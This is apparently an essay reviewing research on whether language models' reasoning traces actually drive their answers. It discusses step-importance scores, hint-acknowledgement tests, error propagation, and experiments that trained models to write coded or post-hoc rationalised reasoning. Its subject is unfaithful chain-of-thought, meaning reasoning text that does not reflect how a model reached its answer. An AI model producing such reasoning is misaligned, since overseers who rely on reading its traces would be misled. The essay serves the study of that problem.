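All five scores are graded, which suits taxometric analysis and avoids the jumps that a pass mark creates. No score should feed into another, the way the pattern list feeds into Young's pipeline. The two acknowledgement scores should come from models made by different developers. These two scores would still depend on the same text, so the analysis should allow them to be correlated within a group.

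The experimenter should keep every run, whether or not the answer changed, and record how far the hint moved the probability of the hinted option. Hints should vary in strength, from a classmate's guess to an answer key. Some prompts should contain an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint, to measure how often answers switch without one.

Each prompt needs repeated samples, perhaps ten, at an ordinary temperature, to separate variation between prompts from variation between attempts at the same prompt. Repeating a measurement on a single trace, for instance by inserting different mistakes, shows how much of the variation is measurement error.

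The test should use many models and many prompts, and every model should answer the same prompts. The researcher can then look for a boundary within one model and one type of task, and check whether it recurs in other models and types of task.

Repeated samples create a problem of their own, because traces from one prompt resemble one another. Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect:

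design effect = 1 + (traces per prompt − 1) × correlation between traces from the same prompt

In a hypothetical example, a model produces 5,000 traces, ten from each of 500 prompts, and the correlation between traces from the same prompt is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so for estimating an average, the sample is equivalent to only about 900 independent traces. An analysis that ignored this would greatly overstate the precision of its results and could mistake clusters of traces from similar prompts for latent classes. A multilevel mixture model can represent the nesting directly. For taxometric analysis, a simpler solution is to draw one trace at random from each prompt, analyse those 500, and repeat this many times. With 500 prompts, a taxon containing 10 per cent of the traces would have 50 members, the recommended minimum.

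Before analyzing ordinary traces, the researcher should test the method on sets with a known structure. One set could combine traces from a standard model with traces from a model trained with Jia and colleagues' methods to rely on its reasoning. If the two models' scores barely overlap, the method should find two groups. Another set could combine traces from many intermediate stages of the same training, with no gap between them. If the method can't tell these sets apart, its results on ordinary traces won't show whether faithfulness is a matter of kinds or of degree.

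Most of this is practical. Five models, each sampled ten times on 500 prompts, would produce 25,000 traces. At the speeds Sun and colleagues report for small models on an A100, a common data-centre processor, truncation would take about 18 minutes and the mistake test about 27 hours. Young paid $48.99 for the judge's verdicts, and at the same rate this many traces would cost about $120. Reasoning models write much longer traces, so testing them would take more time and money. Unlearning is the exception because it takes about 20 minutes per trace, or almost a year of computing for the full set. Using only one model and one trace per prompt would cut that to about a week.

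## Do reasoning steps and answers divide into used and unused, or shade into each other?

Nobody has yet run such a study. Existing experiments score reasoning in one way at a time, usually by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. They cover single steps, whole traces and sets of questions, and the results look different at each level.

### A score for every step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, gave each sentence of a trace a True Thinking Score, which estimates how much that sentence affects the model's answer. They shift the numbers in the sentence by up to 3, cut the trace off there and ask the model for its answer. If the sentence has no numbers, they delete it. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. Each time, they record how much more probable the model's final answer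 is with the original sentence than with the altered one:

necessity effect = difference in probability when the earlier steps are intact

sufficiency effect = difference in probability when the earlier steps are altered

True Thinking Score = (size of necessity effect + size of sufficiency effect) ÷ 2

Suppose a step restates a result that the model has already derived. When the earlier steps are intact, altering the restatement lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.94. When the earlier steps are corrupted, only the restatement still has the right number, and the probability is 0.60 with it and 0.10 without it. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.255. A test of necessity alone would have given it 0.01, making it look almost useless.

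On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the reasoning steps of a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had a mean score of about 0.03. Only 6.4 per cent of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3 per cent above 0.7. The steps above 0.3 contribute at least 0.028 to the mean, so the remaining 93.6 per cent average less than 0.01, and nearly all of them must be very close to zero.

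Larger and newer models also write many steps with tiny scores. On MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems, the share of steps scoring 0.005 or less was nearly 60 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

Zhao and colleagues call such steps "decorative", although they describe the score as continuous. They show that Nemotron3-Super-120B keeps most of its accuracy when they delete the lower-scoring half of its steps. But this would also happen if steps differed only in degree, as long as the lower half contributed very little.

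### What a score near zero can mean

The scoring method could produce a peak at zero and a long tail even if steps varied along a single scale, though that shape looks like a large group of unused steps and a few used ones. The score ignores whether a step helps or hurts, so if effects followed one bell curve centred on zero, the scores would have a similar shape, with a peak at zero and a tail on one side.

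The probability scale also hides a step's effect when the model is already sure of its answer. Suppose a step raises the log-odds of the answer by 2. An answer that started at a probability of 0.5 gains 0.38, one that started at 0.99 gains 0.009, and one that started at 0.999 gains less than 0.001. In the last case the step would count as decorative, although its effect in log-odds is the same. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a model checks that a trigonometric expression simplifies to cot *x*, and altering the check moves its confidence by about six trillionths. The model may have ignored the check, or it may have been so sure already that nothing written at that point could have changed its confidence much.

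Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid altering the text. They stop a trace at each step, let the model continue 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. In one geometry problem, a step in which the model rechecks the set-up did not change this rate, while a similar-looking step about the coordinates of one point raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. Low scores are still ambiguous under resampling, though. Du and colleagues point out that a step may add nothing because it is useless or because the model would have reached the answer anyway.

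*Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a related problem called overdetermination. When a model rewrites a sentence, the new version often says the same thing because the preceding text leaves little else to say, so the test compares two versions of the same step. If the sentence is deleted instead, the model may write the same content later. Macar (2025), in *Thought Branches*, also found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling, so some low scores may be due to the kind of edit.

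A better test would look only at the lowest-scoring steps. If steps below 0.005 are truly unused, the difference between a score of 0.004 and one of 0.001 is noise, and a second measure should not rank those steps in the same order. If they are the low end of a continuum, the two rankings should partly agree, as long as both measures are precise enough to show it. Zhao and colleagues compare the necessity and sufficiency effects of the same steps and often find that they differ widely, but they classify each effect only as above or below average, which is too coarse to rank the lowest-scoring steps.

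They also looked for an internal mechanism. They took the average difference in a model's activations between high-scoring and zero-scoring steps, then added it to the activations at altered steps the model had been ignoring. In the distilled Qwen model, on one set of competition problems, the model then followed the error and changed its answer in 55 per cent of cases at the most responsive layer, compared with 4 per cent for a random change. So something inside the model governs whether it uses a step.

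That mechanism might work like a switch or like a volume control. When Zhao and colleagues recalculated the difference using steps from successively higher score ranges, its effect grew roughly linearly. Steps below 0.03 gave a negligible effect, which they interpret as an "implicit decision boundary" in the model. But if the effect were simply proportional to the score, it would be only a thirtieth as large at 0.03 as at 0.9, and an experiment could easily miss that. The linear growth doesn't rule out distinct kinds of steps either, because the higher ranges might contain a larger share of fully used steps.

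Attempts to sort steps by what is wrong with them have not produced clearly separate kinds either. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) scores traces for five types of unfaithful step, and the severities of two of these types correlate at 0.937 across 12,004 cases. The paper treats the types as overlapping facets of unfaithfulness and does not claim that each has its own cause.

### Does the answer arrive all at once?

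A model could also rely on its reasoning up to some point and ignore the rest. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped reasoning traces after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. They rescaled the confidence values for each trace so that 0 was the confidence without any reasoning and 1 was the confidence after the full trace. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH problems, most values were close to 0 or 1.

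These two peaks are weak evidence because the method tends to produce them. The rescaling fixes both ends, and the experimenters dropped traces in which reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5. A long, steady climb in log-odds would also leave most of the values near 0 or 1. The largest gain from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is more persuasive because the two would be almost equal in a steady climb.

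After this jump, which Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary, the text still mattered, but much less. When they corrupted a fifth of the numbers after the boundary in AIME traces, 95 per cent of the answers stayed the same. When they corrupted half, 72 per cent did. When they corrupted numbers before the boundary instead, the figures were 61 and 27 per cent, although that test left out the later text, where the model might have recovered.

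Du and colleagues found that when Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length and got a problem wrong, the chance of ending at that wrong answer rose gradually in 59 per cent of traces and suddenly in 24 per cent. They counted a rise as sudden if one step accounted for at least half of it. With the longer reasoning switched off, sudden rises were slightly more common than gradual ones.

The two methods may disagree because they measure different things. A model that has done most of a long multiplication will give a wrong answer if an experimenter stops it before the final addition, yet it may be almost certain to finish correctly if left alone. Forced answers would show a jump at the last line, while resampling would show that the correct result was already likely before then. A jump separates earlier steps from later ones within a trace, but it doesn't divide traces into faithful and unfaithful ones,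 since every trace could have such a jump and its position could vary smoothly from the first sentence to the last.

### Errors that carry through to the answer

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests how often a mistake in the reasoning leads to a wrong answer. The experimenters took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. As in the mistake test, they put an error in one step and let the model continue from there. They counted the error as propagating if the new answer was wrong.

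Errors propagated in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), 22.3 per cent on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy on the three was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent respectively, so it seems to follow its written reasoning more closely on questions that are harder for it.

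But the comparison mixes difficulty with the type of error. On GSM8K the experimenters changed a number or an arithmetic operation, while on the other two they inserted misleading text, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. So they tried both types of error on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, a hard task from BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the percentage of errors that propagated.

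| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Misleading text | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Both types of error propagated more often on the harder task, but the rate rose much more for wrong numbers (about 61 points) than for misleading text (about 12). A wrong number damages the calculation that an arithmetic task requires. On two other tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, wrong numbers propagated slightly less often than misleading text.

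The paper reports that difficulty accounts for 98.8 per cent of the explained deviance, where deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits the data. The explained deviance is the part that difficulty, error type and their interaction account for together. By a rough calculation from the published rates, it is about 11 per cent of all the deviance. Most of what determines whether a particular error propagates is therefore still unknown, and could include a hidden division between traces.

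The cleanest evidence on difficulty comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all have the same four-option format and the same types of error. Propagation ranges from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in global facts, with no gap wider than about 7 points between neighbouring subjects among those listed. Some of the subjects with the highest rates have fewer than 100 cases, so their exact rates are uncertain. The subjects seem to form a continuum, but as with the rates of whole models, the individual traces behind each rate could still divide into used and unused.

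### Perfect agreement on a yes-or-no label

The same paper sorts the model's responses into three types. In error propagation, the model follows the faulty step to a wrong answer. In self-correction, it detects the fault and recovers. In silent bypass, it continues as if the fault were not there. Two annotators who independently labelled 500 responses agreed every time on whether an error had propagated (Cohen's κ = 1.00).

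The annotators' agreement does not show that propagation is a natural category with a sharp edge, because the instructions told them to choose that label whenever the final answer was wrong, and a final answer is right or wrong by construction. Two people with an answer key would agree just as well about which pupils had passed an exam, even if the pupils' knowledge varied smoothly. The labels also hide differences in how far the model used its reasoning, since a model that reads a faulty step closely and rejects it gets the same "did not propagate" as one that never used the step.

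The share of responses labelled silent bypass depends on how the term is defined. The experimenters gave a language-model judge four versions of its instructions and had it relabel the 15,336 responses in which no error had propagated. The share was 4.0 per cent under one version and 89.2 per cent under another. In a typical borderline case, the altered step gives the value of "not(True)" as True, and the model then uses the correct value, False, without comment. The text doesn't show whether the model ignored the claim or silently rejected it.

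The large differences between judges suggest that many responses would be classified differently under different rules. The human annotators agreed on 97.4 per cent of responses, even with all the labels in use, because they had written criteria for handling such cases.

Even the right-or-wrong label had errors. On BIG-Bench Hard, the program that extracted the model's answers sometimes picked up a stray letter "A" and marked a correct answer wrong. In a random sample of 25 responses from that benchmark, the annotators found propagation in 24 per cent, compared with 44 per cent under the automatic labels. The order of the three benchmarks did not change, but the 40.9 per cent figure is probably too high.

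The experimenters also tried to change the model's behaviour by adding to its activations a direction associated with error propagation. The responses stayed the same at every strength they tried, and they conclude in an appendix that the type of behaviour is not a continuous property that adding a direction can shift. That conclusion is too strong. Random directions had no effect either, so the chosen direction may not control the behaviour. When the experimenters used a combination of eight directions, about a quarter of the responses with propagated errors did change.

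### Answers that are readable early

Difficulty also affects how early a model's answer becomes predictable. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict the final answer from any point in the trace, and compared it with a language-model monitor given only the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model is producing text that reads as undecided when its answer is already predictable from its activations.

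Their main measure compares how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise as the trace unfolds. A value near zero means they rise at about the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU, where many questions need only recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the values were 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

DeepSeek-R1's results differ strikingly between the two sets of questions, but two sets cannot show whether a boundary separates easy tasks from hard ones, and GPT-OSS's score on the harder set falls between the extremes. The curves are also averages over many questions. If each trace jumped to its answer at a different moment, the average would still rise smoothly, so the gradual rise on GPQA-Diamond is compatible with the sudden commitments that Scalena and colleagues describe.

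Differences among the MMLU traces are more relevant to whether traces fall into distinct kinds. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90 per cent confident from start to finish. These traces contained fewer than half as many moments of apparent doubt or realisation per step as the others. But Boppana and colleagues chose the 90 per cent threshold to pick out the most extreme cases, and the same difference would appear if confidence varied smoothly across traces.

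An answer can also be readable before it is settled. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds that models doing arithmetic could often give the right answer straight from the prompt, then became less able to give it partway through their reasoning. Under a strict definition, in which an answer counts as settled only if no later interruption produces a wrong one, 40 to 84 per cent of traces settled only at the very end. An early probe reading therefore shows that information about the answer is present, but the remaining steps may still affect how the model uses it.

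### More answers, or larger effects?

A model may not use its reasoning on easy questions because it can recall the answers. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, tested this idea by asking four small models the same questions in eight languages. Models have seen far less text in Yoruba than in English, so they should recall less in Yoruba and depend more on their written reasoning. The experimenters replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and measured how far the log-probability of the original answer fell.

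On questions that mainly test knowledge, the answers did depend more on the reasoning in languages with less training text. On mathematics and logic questions, where a model has to work out the answer in any language, there was no such trend. Resck and colleagues then split the average effect into two parts:

average fall = share of answers that fall by more than 0.01 × average fall among those answers

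The share of affected answers rose from 4 per cent in English to 35 per cent in Yoruba, while the average fall among them showed no significant trend. We would expect this pattern if answers divided into two kinds, those a model recalls and those it works out. Changing the language would then alter how many answers belong to each kind, but not how strongly the worked-out answers depend on the reasoning.

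A continuum can produce the pattern too. When a model is nearly certain, its log-odds can drop a long way before its log-probability falls by 0.01, which happens only once the log-odds are below about 4.6. Suppose, for illustration, that a mistake lowers the log-odds by 5 on average and that the drops follow an exponential distribution, so larger drops are increasingly rare. If answers start at log-odds of 20.7, 4 per cent will fall below 4.6. If they start at 9.8, 35 per cent will. Because an exponential distribution has the same shape beyond any point, the answers that fall below 4.6 will end up the same average distance below it in both cases. A lower starting point in one language is therefore enough to produce the pattern, without a separate group of "recalled" answers.

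Another of the study's findings seems to count against this explanation, but the test behind it was weak. The models relied more on reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within a language, they did not rely on it more for less confident answers, as they should if starting confidence were the cause. However, 93 per cent of the English answers had a probability above 0.99, and log-odds of 10 and 20 correspond to probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.999999998, so the confidence scores that Resck and colleagues used hardly differed between such answers.

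The Yoruba data are also limited. Only 35 per cent of attempts produced a usable trace and answer, compared with 97 per cent in English, and the usable answers may be atypical. Whether a difference shows up in the share of affected answers or in the size of the fall also depends on the intervention. When the experimenters kept only the first third of the reasoning, knowledge questions differed from the rest in the size of the fall, and the share of affected answers no longer explained the contrast.

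## Do models fall into types, and does training produce them?

Whole models could fall into types even if their individual steps and answers vary smoothly. The clearest claim that they do is in Basu and Chakraborty's *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which tested 16 models on up to six sets of questions and sorted the results into three modes of reasoning.

### Three modes of reasoning

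Basu and Chakraborty ask a model to reason step by step, and they split its reply into sentences. They then remove one sentence, show the model the question and the remaining sentences, and ask for the answer again. Step necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also compare the model's accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Two cut-offs define the modes. In "genuine reasoning", step necessity is above 20 per cent and reasoning raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. In "scaffolding", reasoning raises accuracy by that much but step necessity is low. For example, reasoning adds 94 points to Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but step necessity is only 1 per cent. In "decoration", both figures are low. For example, when DeepSeek-V3.2 classifies film reviews as positive or negative, reasoning lowers its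 accuracy by one point and step necessity is 11 per cent.

The table gives step necessity, in per cent, on the two tasks that most of the models attempted.

| Model | Film reviews | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 91.3 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 88.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 53.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 28.4 |
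| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4 | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| Grok-4 non-reasoning | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| GLM-5 | 17.8 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.0 | – |

There are real gaps between groups of models. On arithmetic, seven models score below 16 per cent and four above 87, with only MiniMax and Gemini in between. On film reviews, 11 models score below 18 per cent, three between 35 and 40, and o4-mini scores 88. Moving a cut-off between 18 and 28 per cent would therefore not change the grouping on either task. But the percentage scale may make the groups look tighter than they are. In log-odds, the seven low scorers on arithmetic span 2.6 units, and the widest gap between neighbouring models is 1.8.

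Some models change groups between tasks. Nemotron-Ultra is near the top on arithmetic and near the bottom on film reviews. Kimi-K2.5 counts as scaffolding on arithmetic but as genuine on AG News, where the model sorts news stories into four topics. (The paper gives Kimi's step necessity on AG News as 63 per cent in one table and 39 per cent in another.) So the modes describe, at most, how a model handles a particular task.

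Small changes to the task or the prompt also move models across the 20 per cent line. Basu and Chakraborty wrote some reviews with a single clue and others with conflicting clues, such as bad acting but a good story. Conflicting clues raised step necessity from 8 to 28 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3 to 35 for Claude Opus and from 18 to 30 for GPT-OSS-120B, three models the researchers had classed as decorative. On real reviews, rewording the instructions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's figure from 11.9 to 20.6 per cent. Across four invented tasks, the three models' scores run from 3 to 43 per cent, with no gap between neighbouring scores wider than 10 points.

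### The empty cell

The two cut-offs allow four combinations, but only three occur among the 22 model-task pairs that Basu and Chakraborty classify. Seven pairs are genuine, six are scaffolding and nine are decorative. No pair has high step necessity without a large gain in accuracy. They argue that the absence of this fourth combination validates the framework, because reasoning must help if its steps matter.

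If the two measures were unrelated, about 2.9 pairs would fall in that cell (7 × 9 ÷ 22), and the probability of it being empty would be about 0.01. The measures are therefore probably related, although the calculation treats the pairs as independent even though the same models appear several times. But two continuous measures can also be related in a way that leaves the cell empty. A survey of 22 people might well include nobody who is both very tall and very light, and that would not show that people come in distinct builds. Suppose that step necessity and the gain in accuracy both follow bell curves, with the cut-offs in the same relative positions. The cell will then be empty in about 35 per cent of samples of 22 pairs if the measures correlate at 0.6, and in about 68 per cent if they correlate at 0.8.

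The cell may not be empty. A reasoning step can matter because it leads the model to a wrong answer, so high step necessity does not guarantee a gain in accuracy. The 22 pairs are also fewer than half of those for which the paper reports step necessity. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Nemotron-Ultra has a step necessity of 73 per cent but gets only 26 per cent of the answers right. If reasoning had added more than 20 points, the model's accuracy without it would be about 6 per cent or lower, far worse than guessing.

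### Scores worse than guessing

Other figures in the study are also worse than guessing, which suggests that the software sometimes failed to find an answer in a model's reply. In one test, Basu and Chakraborty showed o4-mini a film review and a single sentence of its own reasoning. The model returned to its original verdict only 1.6 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing between the two possible verdicts would have matched it about half the time. Many replies were probably blank or unreadable and counted as changed answers. If so, o4-mini's step necessity of 88 per cent, the study's strongest example of genuine reasoning, is far too high.

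Kimi-K2.5's accuracy without reasoning has the same problem. It got 3 per cent of the film reviews right when it had to answer at once, and none in a follow-up with three differently worded prompts. Random guessing would get about half right, so these scores are weak evidence for Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that Kimi cannot answer without reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty had already found and fixed one error of this sort. An early version of their software extracted the wrong topic names from Claude Opus's replies on AG News, so the model scored 27 per cent for accuracy and 73 per cent for step necessity. After the correction, the figures were 86 and 3.5 per cent. The error had made a model with very low step necessity look like a genuine reasoner. Some other results still combine low accuracy with high necessity, including Gemini's on AG News (36 and 76 per cent). Basu and Chakraborty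 attribute Gemini's figures to real mistakes in its reasoning. Reading a sample of the raw replies would show whether they are right.

### Twelve models on the hint test

The acknowledgement rates from Young's hint test look more like a continuum. In ascending order, the 12 models scored 39.7, 56.3, 56.9, 60.9, 62.8, 68.3, 73.1, 74.8, 75.3, 81.0, 84.9 and 89.9 per cent. The lowest scorer, Seed-1.6-Flash, is 16.6 points below the next model, but no other gap is wider than 6 points, and one outlying model is not enough to establish a type.

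These averages hide large differences between types of hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4 per cent of the grader hints it followed but 24.2 per cent of the professor hints. GPT-OSS-120B came second overall, yet it acknowledged 16.7 per cent of the hints that claimed it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Models whose behaviour divides sharply by type of hint could therefore still produce evenly spaced averages.

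The models split more widely in their final answers, the text they write for the user after reasoning. Young searched these answers for keywords and found that five models mentioned the hint in fewer than 10 per cent of them, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in more than 70 per cent. All seven mentioned it in about 90 per cent or more of their reasoning traces. The split may come from the style of the final answers, since a reply that is only a letter cannot mention a hint.

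The two studies also differ on GPT-OSS-120B, which has the second-highest acknowledgement rate in Young's study but some of the lowest step necessity in Basu and Chakraborty's. This fits the earlier evidence that acknowledgement and dependence may be separate properties, so a typology based on one may not apply to the other.

### Why a dozen models are too few

Neither pattern can show whether models come in types, because a small set of scores often has wide gaps by chance. If 12 scores fell at random across the range Young found, the widest gap would average about 14 points and would reach 16.6 points roughly one time in five. The widest gap among the 13 arithmetic scores in the table is 34 points, between Gemini and o4-mini. Scores scattered at random over the same range would have a gap at least that wide about 7 per cent of the time. The 34-point gap is therefore suggestive, but the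 calculation ignores any errors in the scores.

Taxometric analysis needs about 300 cases, with at least 50 in the smaller group. Related models tend to behave alike, so there are fewer independent cases than models. For example, DeepSeek-R1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, two of the four high scorers on arithmetic, learned from the reasoning traces of the same larger model.

A wide gap between models on one task may also disappear on another. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* scores nine models on how closely the point where the trace states the answer matches the point where the model's activations favour it. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge-heavy questions, four models score about 0.9 and the other five score between 0.13 and 0.25. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all nine score between 0.69 and 0.82. The MMLU-Pro groups do not follow model size or training.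 The smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models are in the high group, and the middle one is in the low group. Among four models from different families, the study detected no significant overall difference, and differences between tasks were larger than differences between models.

### A threshold in training

Finding a cause that switches models from one way of reasoning to another would be better evidence of types than finding gaps between scores. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) looked for such a cause by training small models from scratch on arithmetic.

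Each training example contained a problem, one reasoning step and an answer, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so the answer is 96 instead of −1. The experimenters then corrupted some of the examples. Prompt noise replaced one of the first two numbers in the problem with a random number, and reasoning noise did the same to the first number in the reasoning step. The final answer stayed correct for the original problem. A model could therefore learn to predict the answer from the step, which takes one operation, or from the problem, which takes two.

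They replaced the number in a model's reasoning step with a random one to find out which method the model had learned. Its answer should change if it relied on the step and stay the same if it worked directly from the problem.

They trained separate models at different levels of noise. Below a critical level of reasoning noise, nearly every answer changed when the step changed. Above that level, the share of unchanged answers rose steeply. The critical level depended on prompt noise, because a model gains little by ignoring an unreliable step if the problem is unreliable too.

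Noise is only part of the explanation, because the models relied on the step even without noise, when both methods predict the training answers perfectly. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this reliance to a bias towards simpler rules. As evidence, they found that models tolerated more reasoning noise when the problem had three operations, which made skipping the step harder.

It is unclear how sudden the change is, because the experiments covered only eight non-zero levels of reasoning noise, from 0.1 to 90 per cent. Neighbouring levels differed by as much as a factor of five, so a rise that looks like a jump could be gradual between them.

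### The mixed phase

A single model could also change its method during training. With 1 per cent prompt noise and 10 per cent reasoning noise, the model first learned to use the step. This made it about 90 per cent accurate, because the step was wrong about one time in ten. By the end of training it was ignoring the step and working from the problem, which made it about 99 per cent accurate.

In between, the model went through a mixed phase. It confidently gave the answer implied by both the problem and the step when they agreed, but spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 possible answers when they conflicted. It had learned to check the two methods against each other rather than average them, and its uncertainty rose for a time even though its predictions were improving overall.

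With 10 per cent noise in both the prompt and the reasoning, the model was still in the mixed phase when training ended. With 10 per cent noise in the prompt and 1 per cent in the reasoning, it kept using the step.

These phases are less distinct than their names suggest. Wang, Alazali and Zhong compared the model's predictions with three ideal patterns and named each phase after the closest one, so a model halfway between two patterns would get only one label. The random seed also affected when the phases occurred and sometimes which phase the model ended in.

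A larger model, with five layers instead of three, passed through the early phases so quickly that the temporary rise in uncertainty disappeared. If large language models do the same, few finished models will be in intermediate states, and a survey of them might find two types even though models pass through those states during training.

The types might still belong to tasks rather than whole models. Training text about arithmetic may contain cleaner reasoning than training text about films, and some steps are harder to skip than others. A large model could then use its reasoning on some tasks and ignore it on others, as Nemotron-Ultra may do, and models could differ by degree in how many tasks they use it on. This idea extrapolates from very small models trained only to predict the next word, without the reinforcement learning that developers use to train many reasoning models by rewarding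 correct answers.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Basu and Chakraborty single out reinforcement learning as the main cause of genuine reasoning, but their evidence is weak. They count DeepSeek-R1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-70B as products of reinforcement learning, but these are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, training them to imitate its reasoning traces. They class GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, whereas Young lists reinforcement learning as its training method. Grok-4's developer has not disclosed how it trained the model's reasoning mode, so they infer from the mode's behaviour that it was not trained with reinforcement learning. This is circular, because the training is supposed to explain the behaviour.

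In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared distilled versions of R1 with models trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled models were more likely to give a memorised answer and then write a justification for it.

A fairer test would compare models that differ only in training. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* comes close by comparing three Qwen2.5 models with the versions that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The average match between trace and activations barely changed for the smallest model (0.724 to 0.719), rose for the middle one (0.501 to 0.557) and fell for the largest (0.663 to 0.557). Distillation did not consistently raise or lower the match, or move the models from one type to another.

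Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, report a larger effect of training for reasoning. They replaced a model's activations at the reasoning text with activations from a run without reasoning. They then measured how much less likely the answer became, compared with the same replacement elsewhere in the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, and phi-4, a larger model not trained specifically for reasoning, scored 0.007.

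The 11 models score between 0 and 0.123. The paper describes the lowest scorers as being in "bypass regimes", but bypass is 1 minus the score, so it is a matter of degree. The formula also sets negative and very small effects to zero, which causes some of the clustering at the bottom of the range.

### Types made on purpose

Training can produce recognisable types when experimenters aim for them. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of one model, each to reason badly in a different way, in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. One copy wrote its reasoning in a code, another wrote about an unrelated problem before giving the right answer, and the third wrote a justification for an answer already in the prompt.

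They then compared how much the probability of the answer fell when they paraphrased the reasoning, replaced it with irrelevant reasoning, or removed it. Paraphrasing had the largest effect on the model that wrote coded reasoning. Replacement had little effect on the model that wrote about unrelated problems, and removal had little effect on the model that justified a given answer. The removal result follows partly from the test's design, because the prompt still contained the answer.

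The finished models had different profiles, but the scores generally moved away from a normal model's over several stages of training, faster for some faults than for others. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend checking models throughout training.

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) used training data to vary reasoning by degree. They trained copies of a small model to solve equations, using examples that restated the current equation after every operation, every second operation and so on up to every seventh, or never.

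Copies that often restated the equation were more accurate, and their correct answers usually followed from correct steps. They were also more likely to carry an error forward. Copies that never restated it were no more accurate than a model that answered without reasoning. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning and pattern recognition are "two ends of a spectrum".

The experimenters could set the spacing of the restatements to any value, but behaviour may not change smoothly as the spacing does. Wang, Alazali and Zhong also varied noise by degrees and found a steep change. Whether models fall into types depends on whether behaviour changes gradually as the training data do, and on how many real models end up near any steep change.

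### Two mechanisms in one model

A model may have separate mechanisms for reasoning and for recalling answers. Wang, Li and colleagues tested this by interfering with both. They fine-tuned models to memorise a wrong answer to each question, and separately added a sentence to the reasoning trace saying an expert favoured a different wrong answer.

Each intervention changed some answers in every model and subject tested. With both applied at once, some answers followed the memorised error and others followed the sentence in the trace. The proportions depended on the subject and on the model's size and training.

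The results are harder to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. Wang, Li and colleagues treat resistance to the added sentence as a sign of strong reasoning, but a dependence measure would treat it as a sign of lower faithfulness, because changing the trace did not change the answer.

They also found components that help determine which mechanism prevails. In one distilled Llama model, they identified the 5 per cent of attention heads (components that carry information between words) that best predicted the outcome. When the model gave a memorised wrong answer, replacing the activity of these heads with activity from the original model restored the right answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the same number of randomly chosen heads.

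This could be a switch between two kinds of processing or a gradual change in the balance between them. The experimenters replaced all the selected heads at once and recorded only which answer came out, and either process could have changed the answer. Replacing a few heads at a time and recording the probability of each answer would help to show whether the change is gradual.

Separate mechanisms do not have to produce separate types, because a model can blend them in any proportion. Basu and Chakraborty propose a design for future models that expresses such a blend in symbols:

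probability of an answer = *g* × probability from reasoning + (1 − *g*) × probability from memory

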